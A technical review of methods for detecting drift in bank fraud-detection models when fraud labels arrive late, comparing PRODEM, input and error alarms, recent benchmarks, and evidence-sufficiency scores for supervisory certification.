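PRODEM, which Sethi and colleagues presented at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025, trains a second model to predict which decisions of a bank's fraud model are wrong. The fraud model has to be fast and easy to explain, but the second model can be larger because it doesn't make decisions. It receives the same features as the fraud model and learns both to reproduce that model's scores and to predict its errors. If it predicts an error, a flagged payment counts as a false alarm and an unflagged one as a missed fraud. PRODEM raises an alert if the estimated number of false alarms, or their ratio to caught frauds, rises 25% above its starting value, or if the share of fraud value caught drops by 25%.

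The researchers used two datasets, each covering nine months. One contained card payments, with fraud in 0.42% of approved payments, and the other contained about 5 million card accounts, of which 0.91% were fraudulent. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third, then tested both on the remaining six. In the payment data, 66% of the errors that the second model predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. In the account data, the figures were 68% and 65%. For the better of two baselines that use the fraud model's own uncertainty, they were 51% and 48% in the payment data and 45% and 49% in the account data.

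| Method | Signal | First alarm, payments | First alarm, accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Distribution of the 20 main features | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Distribution of the features | Month 6 | Month 5 |
| Maximum class probability | The model's confidence | Month 6 | Month 5 |
| Entropy | The model's uncertainty | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| PRODEM | Predicted errors | Month 4 | Month 4 |

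PRODEM raised its alarm one to two months before the baselines. But Sethi and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for it, and because performance fell substantially in both datasets, the test doesn't show how often PRODEM would alert a bank whose model is working well. Any of the baselines would also have raised its alarm earlier with a lower threshold. The estimates matched the direction of the changes better than their size. In the payment data, the fraud model's false alarms rose by 201%, compared with an estimated 170%, and the share of fraud value it caught fell by 56%, compared with an estimated 34%. In the account data, that share fell by 32%, compared with an estimated 51%.

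The test also leaves no time for labels to arrive, a flaw that a backtest with old labels avoids. The second model trained on month 3 and started work in month 4, although Sethi and colleagues put the label delay at one to six months. If a bank waited 120 days for the month 3 labels, the second model would be ready at the end of month 7, which is month 4 of the test, the month of the alarm. The published formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the true amount of fraud, which the bank doesn't know yet. The count of false alarms doesn't have this problem.

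### Alarms from inputs and alarms from errors

Most drift alarms follow either the model's inputs or its errors. A common input alarm is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides payments into groups and compares each group's share now, a, with its earlier share, e:

PSI = sum over the groups of (a − e) · ln(a/e).

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 0.2 as the usual alarm threshold for the population stability index (PSI) in finance. If the share of foreign payments rises from 10% to 30%, the PSI is 0.27 and the bank gets an alarm, although the model may work as well as before. If a gang doubles a rare kind of payment from 0.1% to 0.2% of a million payments, the PSI is only 0.0007, although half of the 1,000 extra payments may be fraudulent. Statistical tests on large samples, by contrast, detect even tiny changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain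 models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none indicated a practical problem.

Error alarms compare the model's recent errors with earlier ones, so they can detect concept drift only after the labels arrive. They also react to some harmless changes. Suppose the bank's model flags 60% of frauds and 0.6% of genuine payments. At 1% fraud, its precision is 50%. If fraud falls to 0.5%, precision drops to 33%, although the model still flags the same share of each class. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall, the share of frauds flagged, and specificity, the share of genuine payments passed, because neither depends on how common fraud is. In their simulations, a change in class frequency alone caused no extra alarms with this method. The same change raised the false-alarm probability of DDM, a standard error detector, by up to 70 percentage points.

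Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared an input alarm with error alarms on simulated streams of 20,000 cases with a change in the middle. The input alarm, a classifier trained to distinguish new cases from old ones, detected every pure change in the inputs but missed every concept change. The error alarms also went off when only the inputs had changed, and one of them, DDM, went off on 80% of the streams without any change. Retraining after a harmless change used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896.

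Oda's own monitor separately measures changes in the inputs and changes in the link between inputs and labels. It made no mistakes in these tests, but a competing method that Oda re-implemented detected large changes much faster. Late labels also delayed the monitor's detection of concept drift, from about 1,300 cases with immediate labels to 2,300 when labels were 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they were 2,000 late.

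Two other benchmarks from 2026 compare many detectors:

- Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled the data to remove any existing drift, then inserted changes at random points. An alarm counted as correct only within a fixed window around the change. The detectors SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best, and settings tuned on other datasets beat the defaults.
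- Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, showed that the ranking depends on the classifier whose errors the detectors follow. On one stream, DDM was the best of three detectors with a simple Bayesian classifier and the worst with a decision tree. Gradual drift was harder to detect than sudden drift.

False-alarm rates measured on shuffled data can be far lower than those on data in its original order. Prati and de Faria set thresholds on shuffled electricity and flight data so that 5% of runs would have a false alarm. When they ran the same data in the original order, with no inserted changes, 68% to 99% of runs had one. This was partly because neighbouring cases resemble each other and partly because the data really drifted. When they set the thresholds on the original order instead, the false alarms disappeared, but the detectors lost nearly all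 their ability to detect inserted changes.

An error alarm can also fail because the model adapts too quickly. Many detectors add up the excess errors and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 33 points but the model recovers within 100 cases, the sum reaches only about 33. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found that such a detector, with a threshold of 50, missed a jump of this size in all 100 runs. With a threshold of 25, it missed 8% of jumps of this size and 96% of 50-point jumps. These tests assume that each label arrives before the next prediction. The problem is much less of a concern for a bank that retrains monthly, because the errors accumulate before its model can recover.

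### Evidence scores for the blind period

Banks also have to show supervisors that their models still work. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, the US guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, requires banks to compare predictions with outcomes but doesn't define adequate evidence while outcomes are pending. The paper, one of two that Solozobov published on the subject in April 2026, proposes a score between 0 and 1:

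S = A · (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P).

C is the share of decisions with a known label, and F is freshness, which decays by about 2% a day. R is the model's reliability, here its F1 score, and P measures how closely current payments resemble the training data. The factor A lowers the score further if C or R is below a minimum. A score below 0.5 counts as insufficient evidence. While labels are missing, the bank estimates R and P from the distributions of features and the model's scores, and from the model's uncertainty.

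Solozobov's test used 590,540 online payments over 182 days. A simple model trained on the first 30 days scored the payments in five later 30-day windows, and Solozobov added artificial changes.

| Change | Windows with a detected change | True F1, first window | True F1, last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three features | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
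| Most frauds relabelled as genuine | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

In the first window, the noise did not change the model's F1, but the estimated score fell enough to count as a detection. When relabelling reduced the F1 almost to zero, the estimated score didn't move. The detections therefore responded to changes in the inputs, not in the model's performance. Solozobov also counted a detection only if the score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same window without the artificial change. A bank cannot make that comparison in live use.

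The score falls over time even without drift. In a simulation of this case, it fell below 0.5 after about 32 days, largely because half of its weight is on completeness and freshness, which decline while labels are missing. The score is therefore more useful for telling when a bank needs new labels than for telling whether its model has got worse.

The other paper is the LendingClub study, in which Solozobov's four monitors could not detect simulated concept drift. The study applies a model trained on loans from 2008 to loans from 2009 to 2018. Each monitor that passes its threshold adds to an alert score. Even without simulated drift, the alert was already "critical" in 2011, and from 2012 on all four monitors were above their thresholds every year, so further changes could no longer raise the alert. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017 and was still 25% in 2018, so the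 alert may well have been justified. But the evaluation doesn't compare the alert with the model's actual errors, and a 2008 model that is never updated is an extreme case.

### What the bank can certify, and when

Different kinds of evidence become available at different times after a payment.

| Time after the payment | Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Features and scores | The mix of payments has changed, or a data feed is broken | Whether the model makes more errors |
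| Days | Phone calls about random payments | The fraud rate among approved payments, within a margin | Small attacks, customers who don't answer |
| One to four weeks | Complaints, compared with earlier payments at the same age | More reported fraud, even if the inputs look the same | Frauds that surface slowly, changes in reporting speed |
| Over 120 days | Mature labels | Precision and recall for that period | Current performance, unreported fraud, refused payments |

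Comparing the number of complaints about each week's payments at the same age takes little work and can reveal concept drift. A week's payments at the example bank include about 2,330 frauds, of which about 440 have led to a complaint within seven days of the payment. If frauds occurred independently, this count would have a standard deviation of about 21, so a 15% rise in fraud would increase it by about three standard deviations. Real frauds come in bursts, so the count normally varies more than this.

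Recall is much harder to measure early. Suppose investigators confirm 6,000 frauds among the flagged payments, and the bank phones 1,000 random customers whose payments the model passed. If 4 of these payments were fraudulent, the model missed between 1,100 and 10,100 frauds, with 95% confidence, so its recall is between 37% and 85%.

Before the labels mature, the bank can certify the model's precision and recall as of about four months ago, and an upper limit on the current fraud rate among approved payments. Applying an older result to today requires an assumption about how fast fraud changes, as Deng's drift allowance does. A lack of input alarms does not justify that assumption, because pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* therefore recommends checking the model against true labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap in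 evidence the institution can tolerate.
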